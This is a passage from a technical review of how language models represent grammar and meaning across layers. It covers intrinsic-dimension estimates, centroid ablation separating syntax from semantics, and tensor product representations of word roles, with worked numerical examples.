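*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) divided token clouds by part of speech, using 539 documents, two encoders and two decoders. Function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", tended to reach their highest dimension in earlier layers than nouns and other content words, and to drop from it sooner. A classifier given only geometric measurements of a token at each layer, not the word itself, distinguished function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the researchers scrambled the measurements.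 It chose the right one of seven parts of speech 52.9% of the time, compared with 17.1% with scrambled measurements.

Vallisa and colleagues suggest that the dimension of function words rises while a model represents the relations they could have with other words, and falls once it has identified the right one. This could be true of an encoder, but in a decoder, the vector at the first "The" of "The doctor helped the lawyer" can't depend on "doctor", so the model can't identify the relation between the two words at that position, however many layers it has.

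### What the estimates actually measure

Nearly every study finds that estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that this can't reflect a rise in the true dimension. Their proof relies on the layers of most networks being Lipschitz maps, which can stretch the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can bend, fold or flatten a cloud of points but can't increase its dimension, just as bending and limited stretching can't turn a line into a filled square.

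The true dimension is even less useful for language models. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so their hidden states form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero in every layer.

In the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested, the estimates rose because the distances to near and slightly further neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushed the ratios of those distances towards 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, the TwoNN formula gives an estimate of 5.5 for that point alone. Adding 1.0 to both distances reduces the ratio from 1.2 to 1.1 and raises the estimate to 10.5.

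An estimate can still be informative if it describes the cloud at one scale. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip that is 100 units long and 0.01 wide. Neighbours are typically much further apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the strip's width to 100, the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the width affects which points are neighbours only in the second. By this reading, a peak means that more kinds of variation have become large enough to affect distances, not that the layer has created new ones.

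This fits another of Schulte and Rügamer's findings, that the estimates closely followed an entropy measuring how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Both rose in early layers and fell in later ones. The same link may not hold for the tokens of one text. Skean and colleagues found that a similar entropy dipped in Pythia's middle layers, while Viswanathan and colleagues found that dimension peaked there or slightly earlier. A few very long vectors can lower the entropy without much affecting most points' neighbours, which might explain the difference.

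A second criticism concerns the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared last-token vectors for passages ending in nouns with those for passages ending in prepositions. The noun vectors had a higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the preposition vectors had the higher dimension.

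The reason is that passages ending in the same word form a tight cluster. If a sample of $N$ passages has $n$ different last words, each used equally often, every cluster has $N/n$ members. An estimate that looks as far as neighbour number $k$ stays inside one cluster when $k$ is smaller than this, and then it measures how one word's vector varies with context. When $k$ is larger, the estimate also depends on how different words are arranged. The change begins at

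$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 passages and 64 neighbours, this is about 156 words. Osman and colleagues confirmed the formula in eight models. Ordinary text has no single point like this, because a few words are very common and most are rare. In a random sample of 10,000 sequences, several hundred would end in "the", while many rarer words would each end only one sequence, so the estimate would mix both kinds of measurement.

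The main peak in the middle layers appeared in both cases, so it isn't an effect of vocabulary alone. A second, sharper peak near the end appeared only close to the point of change, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. Late peaks in other studies could have the same cause. The comparison of nested and unnested clauses is less likely to be affected, because the paired sentences end in the same words. The results for parts of speech are more at risk because a single document may contain "the" dozens of times and most of its nouns only once or twice.

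### Why the two studies disagree

The two main findings conflict less than they seem to. In the protein models, homology became clearer throughout the peak and was clearest after it. In the language models, probes reached nearly their best accuracy during the peak and kept it afterwards. Cheng and colleagues asked when information first becomes available, while Valeriani and colleagues asked where it most influences the distances between representations.

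The two studies also found similar depths for text. The best layer for sentiment in Llama 2 was about 30% of the way through the model, within the range where intrinsic dimension peaked in four of the five models in the later study. The studies differ on whether the dimension is high or low at that depth.

Cheng and colleagues suggest two possible causes, the type of test and the pooling rule. The type of test probably explains a lot. In this invented example, the first coordinate encodes sentiment and the second encodes the subject.

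| Sentence | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| The film was superb | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The soup was superb | (1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| The film was terrible | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The soup was terrible | (−1, 10) | (−1, 1) |

A linear probe that reads the first coordinate classifies every sentence correctly in both layers. But each sentence's nearest neighbour has the opposite sentiment in the earlier layer and the same sentiment in the later one. If a real layer shrank many unrelated directions in this way, its dimension would fall and neighbouring sentences would more often share a sentiment, but a probe would be no more accurate. This is what the two studies found, each using its own kind of test.

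It can't be the whole explanation, because earlier work with linear probes also found iGPT's most useful features in its intermediate layers. Information about the image becomes harder to read towards the end of iGPT even with a probe, while this mostly doesn't happen in the language models.

Pooling also matters, at least when the test uses neighbours. Osman and colleagues found that in early and middle layers, nearly all of a last-token vector's closest neighbours came from passages ending in the same word, as long as the sample had enough of them. A neighbour test on such vectors would mostly detect the last word, even if a probe could recover much about the rest of the passage. Averaging reduces the influence of any one word. But pooling seems to affect the signal's strength more than its location, since the translation test gave its best results in the central layers with every pooling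 rule Acevedo and colleagues tried. Valeriani and colleagues also found that averaging lowered the dimension without changing the overall shape of the profile, although they tested this on an image network that wasn't a transformer.

The choice of estimator probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues used TwoNN and Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE, but Baroni and colleagues also used TwoNN, on last-token vectors, and still found that the peak in intrinsic dimension roughly coincided with the layers where probes performed best.

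The kind of data is the hardest explanation to rule out. The labels for proteins and images are categories, and a model can represent a category well by placing all its members close together, which lowers the dimension. Sentences can differ in who acted, on whom, when, where and why, and a representation that kept all of these distinctions would need many dimensions. The two studies also used different texts. Valeriani and colleagues measured the dimension on the film reviews whose sentiment they tested, while Cheng and colleagues measured it on general text and trained their probes on other sentences. Film reviews vary in fewer ways than general text, so the same layer could have a low dimension for reviews and a high one for general text.

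### An experiment that could decide

An experiment that varied one factor at a time could separate these explanations. It would need to use the same sentences for the dimension estimates and the tests of meaning. For each sentence, such as "The doctor helped the lawyer", the set would include paraphrases and a version with the roles reversed. All of them would end in the same word, such as "yesterday", and a full stop, so that the identity of the last token couldn't reveal which sentences shared a meaning.

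Researchers would then represent every sentence by its last token and by the mean of its tokens, and test both vectors at every layer in two ways. The neighbour test would check whether a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to its reversal. The probe would have to tell paraphrases from reversals in sentences with new words and new structures. The possible results point to different causes:

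| Result | Likely cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| The neighbour test does best after the peak, and the probe levels off during it, with both pooling rules | Type of test |
| Means do best after the peak and last tokens during it, in both tests | Pooling |
| Both tests do best during the peak, with both pooling rules | Kind of data |

In the last case, the next step would be to repeat the tests on iGPT, which is also a decoder, with both pooling rules and probes for image classes. If its best layers were still at the minimum, the most likely explanation would be differences between language and images.

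This experiment would locate the information but not show that it requires a high dimension. Cheng and colleagues propose removing layers and limiting the dimension of a layer while the model processes text. For example, researchers could remove the less important directions from the vectors at the peak and check whether the model can still answer who received help. They would also have to remove the same number of directions from layers outside the peak for comparison, since damage to any layer might make the answers worse.

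## Separating a sentence's meaning from its syntax

A sentence vector reflects how a sentence is built as well as what it means. "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same grammatical pattern as "We can barely see the stars", and nearly the same meaning as "The rules must be followed with care". If a model encoded the two kinds of information separately, researchers could remove one from the vector and leave the other intact. Acevedo and colleagues tried this in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, mainly with DeepSeek-V3.

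### Syntactic and semantic centroids

Averaging the vectors of many sentences keeps what they share and reduces what varies independently between them. If the sentences have the same syntax but unrelated meanings, their average should mostly reflect the syntax. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) used this argument in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* to extract syntax from GPT-2. Linear models could predict a word's part of speech and its depth in the syntactic tree from the averages, but not its frequency or semantic category. They defined semantics as whatever remained after subtracting the average, so their definition also includes any other information the model represents.

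Acevedo and colleagues measure a sentence's meaning and syntax separately. They define syntax as the sentence's template, which is its sequence of parts of speech, such as pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Their dataset has 2,098 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, which fall into 96 templates. Language models wrote the sentences and a "syntax twin" for each one, with the same template but an unrelated meaning. A sentence's syntactic centroid is the average vector of all the twins with its template. Templates have about 22 twins on average, but some have only five.

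The semantic centroid is the average vector of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Wording and word order vary between these languages, but the meaning stays roughly the same. The average excludes the English sentence and its English paraphrase.

A sequence of parts of speech is only a rough description of syntax. For example, "She opened the box with a knife" and "She opened the box with a lid" have the same sequence, but the knife is what she used and the lid is part of the box. The researchers checked examples of every template and found that each template usually had a single structure. The sequence also doesn't show who did what. "The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor" share a template, so they would have the same syntactic centroid. Their semantic centroids could differ, but the researchers didn't test reversed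 pairs.

### Removing a centroid

To remove a centroid $C$ from a sentence vector $X$, Acevedo and colleagues subtract the part of $X$ that lies along it:

$$X \perp C = X - \frac{X \cdot C}{\lVert C \rVert^2}\, C$$

For example, let $X = (3, 1)$ and let the centroid be $C = (1, 1)$. Their dot product is 4 and the squared length of $C$ is 2, so the formula subtracts $2 \times (1, 1)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $C$. The squared length of the vector falls from 10 to 2, so the component along $C$ accounted for 80% of it. A centroid of $(2, 2)$ would give the same result, because only its direction matters.

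Subtracting the whole centroid instead can create similarity that wasn't there. Suppose a sentence has the vector (1, 0, 0), its paraphrase has (0, 1, 0) and the centroid for both is (0, 0, 3). The formula leaves both vectors unchanged, so their cosine stays at 0. Subtracting the centroid gives (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), whose cosine is 0.9. The researchers saw this effect in DeepSeek-V3 when they subtracted the vectors of Spanish translations.

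### Similarity at each depth

The study measures similarity as 1 minus the average information imbalance across the two directions. Unrelated sets of sentences score about 0, and sets with the same nearest neighbours score about 1.

The similarity between sentences and their syntax twins was above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the last six tokens end to end. It was lower when they averaged the tokens, which removes word order, but still above 0.4 in every layer. However, a model could score high without representing syntax in detail. If every sentence's nearest neighbour were a random one of the 21 others with its template, and those 21 were also the closest in the other set, the neighbour's average rank there would be about 11 out of 2,098, giving a similarity of 0.99. A model could therefore score well in its first layers just by registering the word class of each token.

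Similarity between English paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and lower again in the last layer. Averaging the token representations raised the similarity. Both results match those of the earlier translation test. In Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, similarity peaked much earlier, followed by a deep dip.

Removing semantic centroids greatly reduced paraphrase similarity, most strongly in the central layers, and removing syntactic centroids greatly reduced syntactic similarity. Removing semantic centroids hardly changed syntactic similarity, but removing syntactic centroids clearly reduced paraphrase similarity, though less than removing semantic ones did. The researchers suggest this is because syntax includes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

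After the researchers subtracted the overall mean, the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of DeepSeek-V3's vectors in the central layers. The syntactic share was larger in the first layers and the semantic share in the central ones. A random direction in the 7,168-dimensional space would account for about 0.01%. But a vector that loses 40% of its squared length is still 77% as long as before, and the study doesn't establish whether the rest encodes syntax and meaning that the averages miss, or other information.

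The syntactic share also developed earlier than the semantic share. Early in the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, syntactic centroids alone accounted for up to about half of the squared length.

### Effects on template classification and paraphrase recall

Acevedo and colleagues also tested how the ablations affect two tasks. In the first, a linear probe identifies a sentence's template. The second uses cosine similarity to search all the paraphrases for the one that matches each original sentence, and counts a success if the right one is in the top three. The table gives the best result in any layer, with template accuracy before the slash and paraphrase recall after it.

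| Centroid removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.55 |
| Semantic | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Another sentence's semantic | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.53 |
| Another template's syntactic | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.54 |

Chance accuracy is about 0.01 for templates and 0.002 for paraphrases. Removing the syntactic centroid therefore eliminates nearly all of the probe's accuracy, while removing the semantic centroid leaves most of the information needed to find a paraphrase. Some of that information may be shared vocabulary, since the researchers excluded only pairs with a word overlap of 0.65 or more.

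### Why recall rises while neighbourhood similarity falls

Removing syntactic centroids made it easier to find the right paraphrase but lowered the neighbourhood similarity between originals and paraphrases. The results seem to conflict, but the two measures compare different distances. Recall depends on how far each original is from each paraphrase. Neighbourhood similarity depends on how far the originals are from each other, and how far the paraphrases are from each other. Three invented sentences on a line show that the measures can move in opposite directions:

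| Sentence | Paraphrase | Original before ablation | Original after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −4 | −9 |
| B | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 8 |

Before the ablation, each original has the same nearest neighbour among the originals as its paraphrase has among the paraphrases. But all three originals are closest to paraphrase B, so only original B is matched correctly. After the ablation, each original is closest to its own paraphrase, but original B's nearest neighbour among the originals is now C, while paraphrase B's nearest neighbour among the paraphrases is still A.

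Something similar may happen in the real data. The paraphrases had to differ from the originals in syntax, so an original's syntax can only make it resemble the wrong paraphrases, and removing that syntax should help recall. But templates also carry some meaning. Sentences with the same template as "We must carefully observe the rules" are all about what people can, could or should do, and a paraphrase usually keeps this meaning. If this meaning helps determine which sentences are neighbours, removing it from only the originals would make their neighbourhoods match those of the paraphrases less well.

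The tests also differ in that the reported recall is the highest from any layer, so it could rise even if recall fell in most layers. Each recall figure comes from a single run, so Qwen2's gain of 0.01 is uninformative, although recall rose in all three models. Reporting both measures for the same layers would show how much they actually conflict.

### Whether removal shows linear encoding

Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes an important part of syntax and meaning linearly, as components that add up to the sentence vector. They argue that averaging isolates a property, and that removing the average's direction from a vector also removes that property.

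The semantic centroids seem to separate meaning from syntax fairly well. After the mean is subtracted, their average cosine with the syntactic centroids is only 0.1, and removing the semantic centroids doesn't affect template accuracy. The syntactic centroids separate the two less cleanly if templates carry meaning.

The table's last two rows use mismatched centroids as a control for general damage. Removing these centroids had little effect on either task but more effect on neighbourhood similarity. In the middle layers, with tokens joined end to end, removing the wrong syntactic centroid reduced syntactic similarity so much that the control is of little use there. The researchers leave the cause to future work. The control also removes less of the vector. In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (1, 1) took away 80% of the squared length of (3, 1), but removing (1, −1) would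 take away only 20%. A stricter control would remove an equally large component unrelated to the sentence's syntax or meaning.

Another problem is that template accuracy could fall from 0.85 to 0.10 even if the vectors still contained the template information, because the researchers trained the probe on intact vectors and then removed a direction chosen according to the right answer. Suppose the vectors for two templates centre on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a probe picks the template with the larger coordinate. Removing the matching centroid turns (1, 0.2) into (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) into (0.2, 0). The probe now gets both wrong, but a new probe that picked the smaller coordinate would get both right, so the information is still there. Training a new probe on the ablated vectors would reveal this, but removing the wrong centroid wouldn't.

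Even if the conclusion holds for these sentences, it may not hold for longer ones. The last six tokens cover most of a sentence of 6 to 10 words, but only the end of a 30-word sentence. Longer sentences also rarely share exactly the same sequence of parts of speech, so it would be hard to collect enough matching sentences to compute a centroid.

Finally, the experiments don't show that the model uses these components. The researchers changed vectors after the model had computed them, but never continued the computation with the changed vectors. They expect that centroids could steer a model towards a particular meaning or structure, but haven't tried it.

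### Centroids and concept directions

The linear representation hypothesis is usually about directions that apply to every text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) works with such a direction $d$, one per layer, which represents language. The paper removes it from any hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)^\top d\big)\, d$$

This resembles the formula for removing a centroid, except that $d$ and the reference point $\mu$ are the same for every sentence. The paper makes this change while the model is running. It also steers the model by adding a multiple of $d$, and compares the effect with that of adding random vectors of the same length.

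If sentence vectors are arranged in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each language, averaging a row gives that sentence's semantic centroid, because it removes what is particular to each language and leaves the meaning. Each centroid belongs to one sentence, so the study has about 2,000 of them, and a new sentence would need its own translations. Averaging a column leaves the language instead, and the difference between two column averages gives a concept direction. Different sentences can be placed on the same scale between English and Italian, but how far a vector extends along its own centroid can't be compared across sentences in this way.

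Syntactic centroids are in between, since all sentences with the same template share one. But templates are separate categories, so a centroid doesn't correspond to a change in one attribute, as the step from "king" to "queen" does.

### Learned subspaces for meaning

Other researchers have looked for a subspace, a smaller set of directions that works for all sentences. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, trained a matrix $M$ to make distances match human ratings. For sentence vectors $r_i$ and $r_j$, with $l_{ij}$ as the difference in meaning according to people, they minimised

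$$\big(\lVert M r_i - M r_j \rVert - l_{ij}\big)^2$$

The number of rows in $M$ sets the dimension of the subspace. The table shows the best correlation with human ratings on the STS Benchmark.

| Model | Without a projection | With the best projection | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 0.58 | 0.77 | 64 of 1,024 |
| BERT large | 0.58 | 0.71 | 64 of 1,024 |
| Llama 7B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 16 of 4,096 |
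| GPT-2 large | 0.35 | 0.57 | 16 of 1,280 |

The projections helped considerably, so ordinary distance misses some of the information about meaning. The best dimension doesn't show how many dimensions meaning needs, because a larger matrix can do anything a smaller one can. The worse results in higher dimensions must therefore come from the training, probably because there were too few rated pairs. Pooling may partly explain the lower scores of the decoders, Llama and GPT-2, since Nikolaev and Padó used the last token for decoders and the mean for encoders.

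The best layer also varied, from near the end in BERT and RoBERTa to before the middle in ELECTRA. With 16 dimensions, Llama 7B scored 0.58 about a third of the way through, fell to around 0.3 and recovered to 0.54 in the last layer. This is further evidence that the peak in the middle layers for paraphrases depends on the measurement as well as the model.

Nikolaev and Padó didn't try to keep syntax out of their subspace, but Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained a transformation that splits each sentence vector into a syntactic part, a semantic part and a remainder. Paraphrases had to be close in the semantic part, and sentences with the same template had to be close in the syntactic part. The researchers compared increasingly flexible transformations: sorting the existing coordinates into groups, rotating the space, and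 applying any invertible linear map within set limits.

They then used sentences from another dataset to test whether each part retrieves its own kind of match. A score of 0 means that both parts retrieve a given kind of match equally well, and 1 means that only the correct part retrieves it.

| Transformation | Syntactic matches | Semantic matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting coordinates | 0.33 | 0.16 |
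| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Syntax and meaning therefore separate much better along combinations of coordinates than along single ones. This result, which uses one fixed transformation instead of a direction for each sentence, supports the conclusion of Acevedo and colleagues. But Saha and colleagues found good separation at every depth, whereas paraphrase similarity in DeepSeek-V3 was low in the early layers. A trained transformation can detect a small semantic component that ordinary distances miss. It can also rely on shared words, and Saha and colleagues note that their paraphrases often share many tokens. They tested language models only by retrieval, so they also did not show whether removing the syntactic or semantic part would change what a model writes.

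### Phrase structure in particular coordinates

A stronger claim is that some linguistic information occupies a specific region of the sentence vector. Nastase and Merlo (2024) tested this in *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, using sentences with 14 phrase patterns. They arranged the 768 numbers of Electra's special-token vector in a grid with 32 rows and 24 columns. A small network applied 40 filters to each of six patches of the grid, then compressed the 240 outputs to five numbers used to identify the pattern.

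To trace information back to the grid, they let each of the 240 outputs feed into only one of the five numbers. This lowered the network's F1 score only from 0.997 to 0.977. They then compared the outputs for patterns that differed in one respect, such as a singular or plural phrase. A statistical test found no difference between patterns in 83 of the outputs. In the rest, the differences came mostly from the bottom of the grid, and many came from its last two rows, which hold 48 of the 768 numbers.

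Nastase and Merlo conclude that information about phrases is in specific regions of the vector, not spread over all of it. Their evidence only covers the coordinates this network used, and others could hold copies of the same information. The sentences were also artificial and structurally simple, and the researchers didn't vary the size of the patches. In their later paper, they describe linguistic information as encoded in weighted combinations of dimensions, which fits the poor results Saha and colleagues got from sorting coordinates.

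The two findings are still compatible, because coordinates that vary with phrase structure may also vary with meaning. Setting the 48 numbers to zero and training a new network on the remaining 720 would show whether the region is necessary. Repeating this with other sets of 48 would show whether removing this region has a different effect from removing others of the same size.

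## How word roles are encoded

"The doctor helped the lawyer" and "The lawyer helped the doctor" have the same words and the same grammatical structure. To tell them apart, a model has to record which noun fills which position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. They usually discuss it as a problem for the brain, which also has to connect separate pieces of information, such as a word and its place in a sentence.

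### Why a sum of words is not enough

One version of the linear representation hypothesis treats a hidden state as the sum of the vectors for the concepts it encodes. If the concepts are words, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs})$$

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, raise the same objection to this use of addition as Grindrod did to sums of word vectors. Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have the same vector, which therefore can't be the meaning of either. Likewise, "4 − 7" and "7 − 4" would share a vector, though their values differ.

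The argument is valid, but it only rules out sums in which a word contributes the same vector wherever it appears. Someone who favours sums can reply that the features may be specific to roles:

$$e(\text{cats as subject}) + e(\text{chase as verb}) + e(\text{dogs as object})$$

The reversed sentence would then have different features and a different sum.

McCoy and colleagues object that a model would need too many features if it had one for every combination of word and role. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, it would need 5 million vectors, compared with 50,100 if it had one for each word and one for each role. This objection is not decisive, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

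A better test is whether the features are related to each other. If "cats as subject" and "cats as object" were unrelated features, knowing the vector for one would not help researchers predict the other. If researchers could predict the vector for "cats as subject" from examples where cats appear only as objects, the model would have to be combining words and roles by some rule.

### Tensor product representations

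Paul Smolensky introduced such a rule in 1987, as a way to design networks that could handle structured information. In a tensor product representation, every word (or "filler") has a vector $f$ and every role has a vector $r$. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$, which gives a matrix. The representation of a sentence is the sum of these matrices:

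$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

For a small example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). The verb adds the same matrix to both sentences, so the example leaves it out. "Cats chase dogs" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

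and "dogs chase cats" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of both matrices is (4, 3), the sum of the two word vectors. The second columns differ, so the matrices distinguish the two sentences.

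Reading a role's filler back from the matrix is called unbinding. It uses a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with the chosen role and 0 with every other role. For the subject, this vector is (1, −1), and for the object it is (0, 1). Applied to "cats chase dogs", they give

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \text{cats}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \text{dogs}$$

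The same two vectors applied to the other matrix give "dogs" as the subject and "cats" as the object. Unbinding works because $u$ multiplies the wanted word by 1 and the unwanted one by 0. It is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. At most two role vectors can meet this condition in two dimensions, so adding a role for the verb would require at least three dimensions. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is approximate but can still be accurate.

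Hidden states are vectors, so McCoy and colleagues write the entries of the matrix as one long vector and apply a learned linear map:

$$h \approx W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The map can rotate and stretch the space, so no single coordinate has to correspond to a role. A plain sum of words is the special case in which every word has the same role. The formula keeps part of the idea of role-specific features, since each word-role pair adds its own vector to a sum. But it computes that vector from the word's vector and the role's vector, whereas the vectors for separate features would not be computed this way.

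### Rebuilding sentences from the full stop

Earlier experiments on sentiment and truth had found information about whole statements at the full stop. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the full stop's hidden state holds the entire sentence. They took this hidden state at five depths in seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For each depth, they trained a new transformer to write out the preceding text from that vector alone.

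The simple sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet". There were 16 verbs and 80 occupations, and any occupation could be the subject or the object, giving 102,400 sentences. The new transformers trained on 80% of them and rebuilt the test sentences perfectly for every model and depth. They could do this only if the vector encoded who helped whom.

More complex sentences included passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". Accuracy on these was typically above 50%, and a single wrong word counted as a failure. For lists of three to five nouns, accuracy was typically above 85%.

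The researchers then fitted the formula to the full stop's hidden states and gave its output to the same transformers. If the transformers still produced the right sentence, the formula had captured the information they used. For the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) were enough for perfect accuracy.

For the complex sentences, the roles that fit best were positions counted from both ends. "Sailor" in the example is the ninth word from the start and the fourth from the end. Roles based on syntax, such as "subject of the clause after 'after'", fit substantially worse. Positions might have had an advantage because the transformers had learned to write out words in order, so the researchers trained others to write out the sentence's grammatical structure. Positions still fit better. Using more roles didn't always improve the fit either. For lists of nouns, describing each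 word by the word before it required 301 roles and did worse than using 12 positions.

Surprisingly, the transformers did better on the formula's output than on the real hidden states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on complex sentences was 0.96 with the formula's output and 0.71 with the real hidden states. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real hidden states follow the formula imperfectly, and that the fitted version removes the noise. This is plausible, since the transformers had trained only on real hidden states. But the researchers give the formula the correct words and positions, so its high score doesn't show that the real hidden states contain everything needed to rebuild the sentence.

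### Pairs the formula has never seen

To test whether the models combine words and roles by a rule, McCoy and colleagues used sentences of the form "The spy helped the poet, and the baker helped the pilot". They chose ten nouns for each of the four noun positions and fitted the formula without any sentence that had one of those nouns in its chosen position. They then applied the formula to sentences with up to four of these excluded noun-position pairs.

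If the formula identified the nouns in a sentence but not where the four unfamiliar ones belonged, it would have to place those four at random and would be right once in $4! = 24$ attempts. It did substantially better than that in the middle layers of all seven models, but in the first layer it was sometimes no better than chance.

Two artificial networks served as controls. One combined words and roles according to the formula, and the other represented each word-role pair with an unrelated random vector. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs but failed completely on new pairs in the second network. A good fit is therefore strong evidence of binding only when the pairs are new.

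Success also depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. In three models, accuracy on examples with five unseen pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. Without the penalty, the formula is flexible enough to memorise each pair. The result still holds, because a penalty can't create a regularity that the model's own vectors lack.

The models must therefore have more than a set of unrelated role-specific features, although they could have some of those too. However, the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, and the language models may have seen many of them when training on ordinary text. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce regular vectors only for the pairs it includes.

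### Editing roles inside a model

In the full-stop experiments, a new transformer read the vectors, so those results don't show that the language models themselves use the roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore analysed the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the input's hidden states at every token and layer with the formula's output, keeping the original hidden states only for the fixed instructions and examples. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer.

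In the most successful version, each token's vector contained that token and all earlier ones. An earlier word's role depended on both its own position and the current token's. In the vector for "poet" in "The spy helped the poet", for example, "spy" had the role of a subject noun relative to the object noun. With this version, GPT-OSS's average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task. Versions in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the model's vectors must combine information about several words.

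The formula also makes it possible to change one part of a representation. To replace a word, researchers subtract the matrix for the old pair and add the matrix for the new one. In the small example, replacing the subject "cats" with "dogs" gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

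and unbinding either role from the result gives "dogs", so the matrix now represents "dogs chase dogs".

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and counted an edit as successful if the model answered as though its input had changed in the intended way. The average accuracy was 0.903. The table gives some examples.

| Edit | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
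| Move a letter from one list to another | Predicting program output | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Present tense | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | Present tense | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | Present tense | 0.958 |

These results are better evidence than a good fit because they show that the model's behaviour depends on the individual parts of the representation. In the last row, GPT-OSS also had to change a verb from singular to plural to match the noun that the clause now described.

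### Why changing a role affects more tokens

In "The spy helped the poet.", according to the formula, the vectors at "spy" and every token after it, including the full stop, contain some information about "spy". A full edit that replaces "spy" with "astronaut" changes all these vectors in every layer. McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the word itself. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but accuracy fell substantially when the edit moved a word to a new role. They conclude that information about a word's identity is mostly at its own position, while information about structure is spread over many positions.

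Attention probably explains this. When the model computes who helped the poet, a later position can read the hidden state at "spy" directly, so changing that state changes the result. But a role is a relation between words, and information about it is also stored at other positions. If an edit is meant to turn the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into that of "The polite economists stopped the tourists", but changes only the vectors at "polite", the vectors at "tourists" still reflect the adjective that preceded it. Later positions can read both the edited and the unedited vectors.

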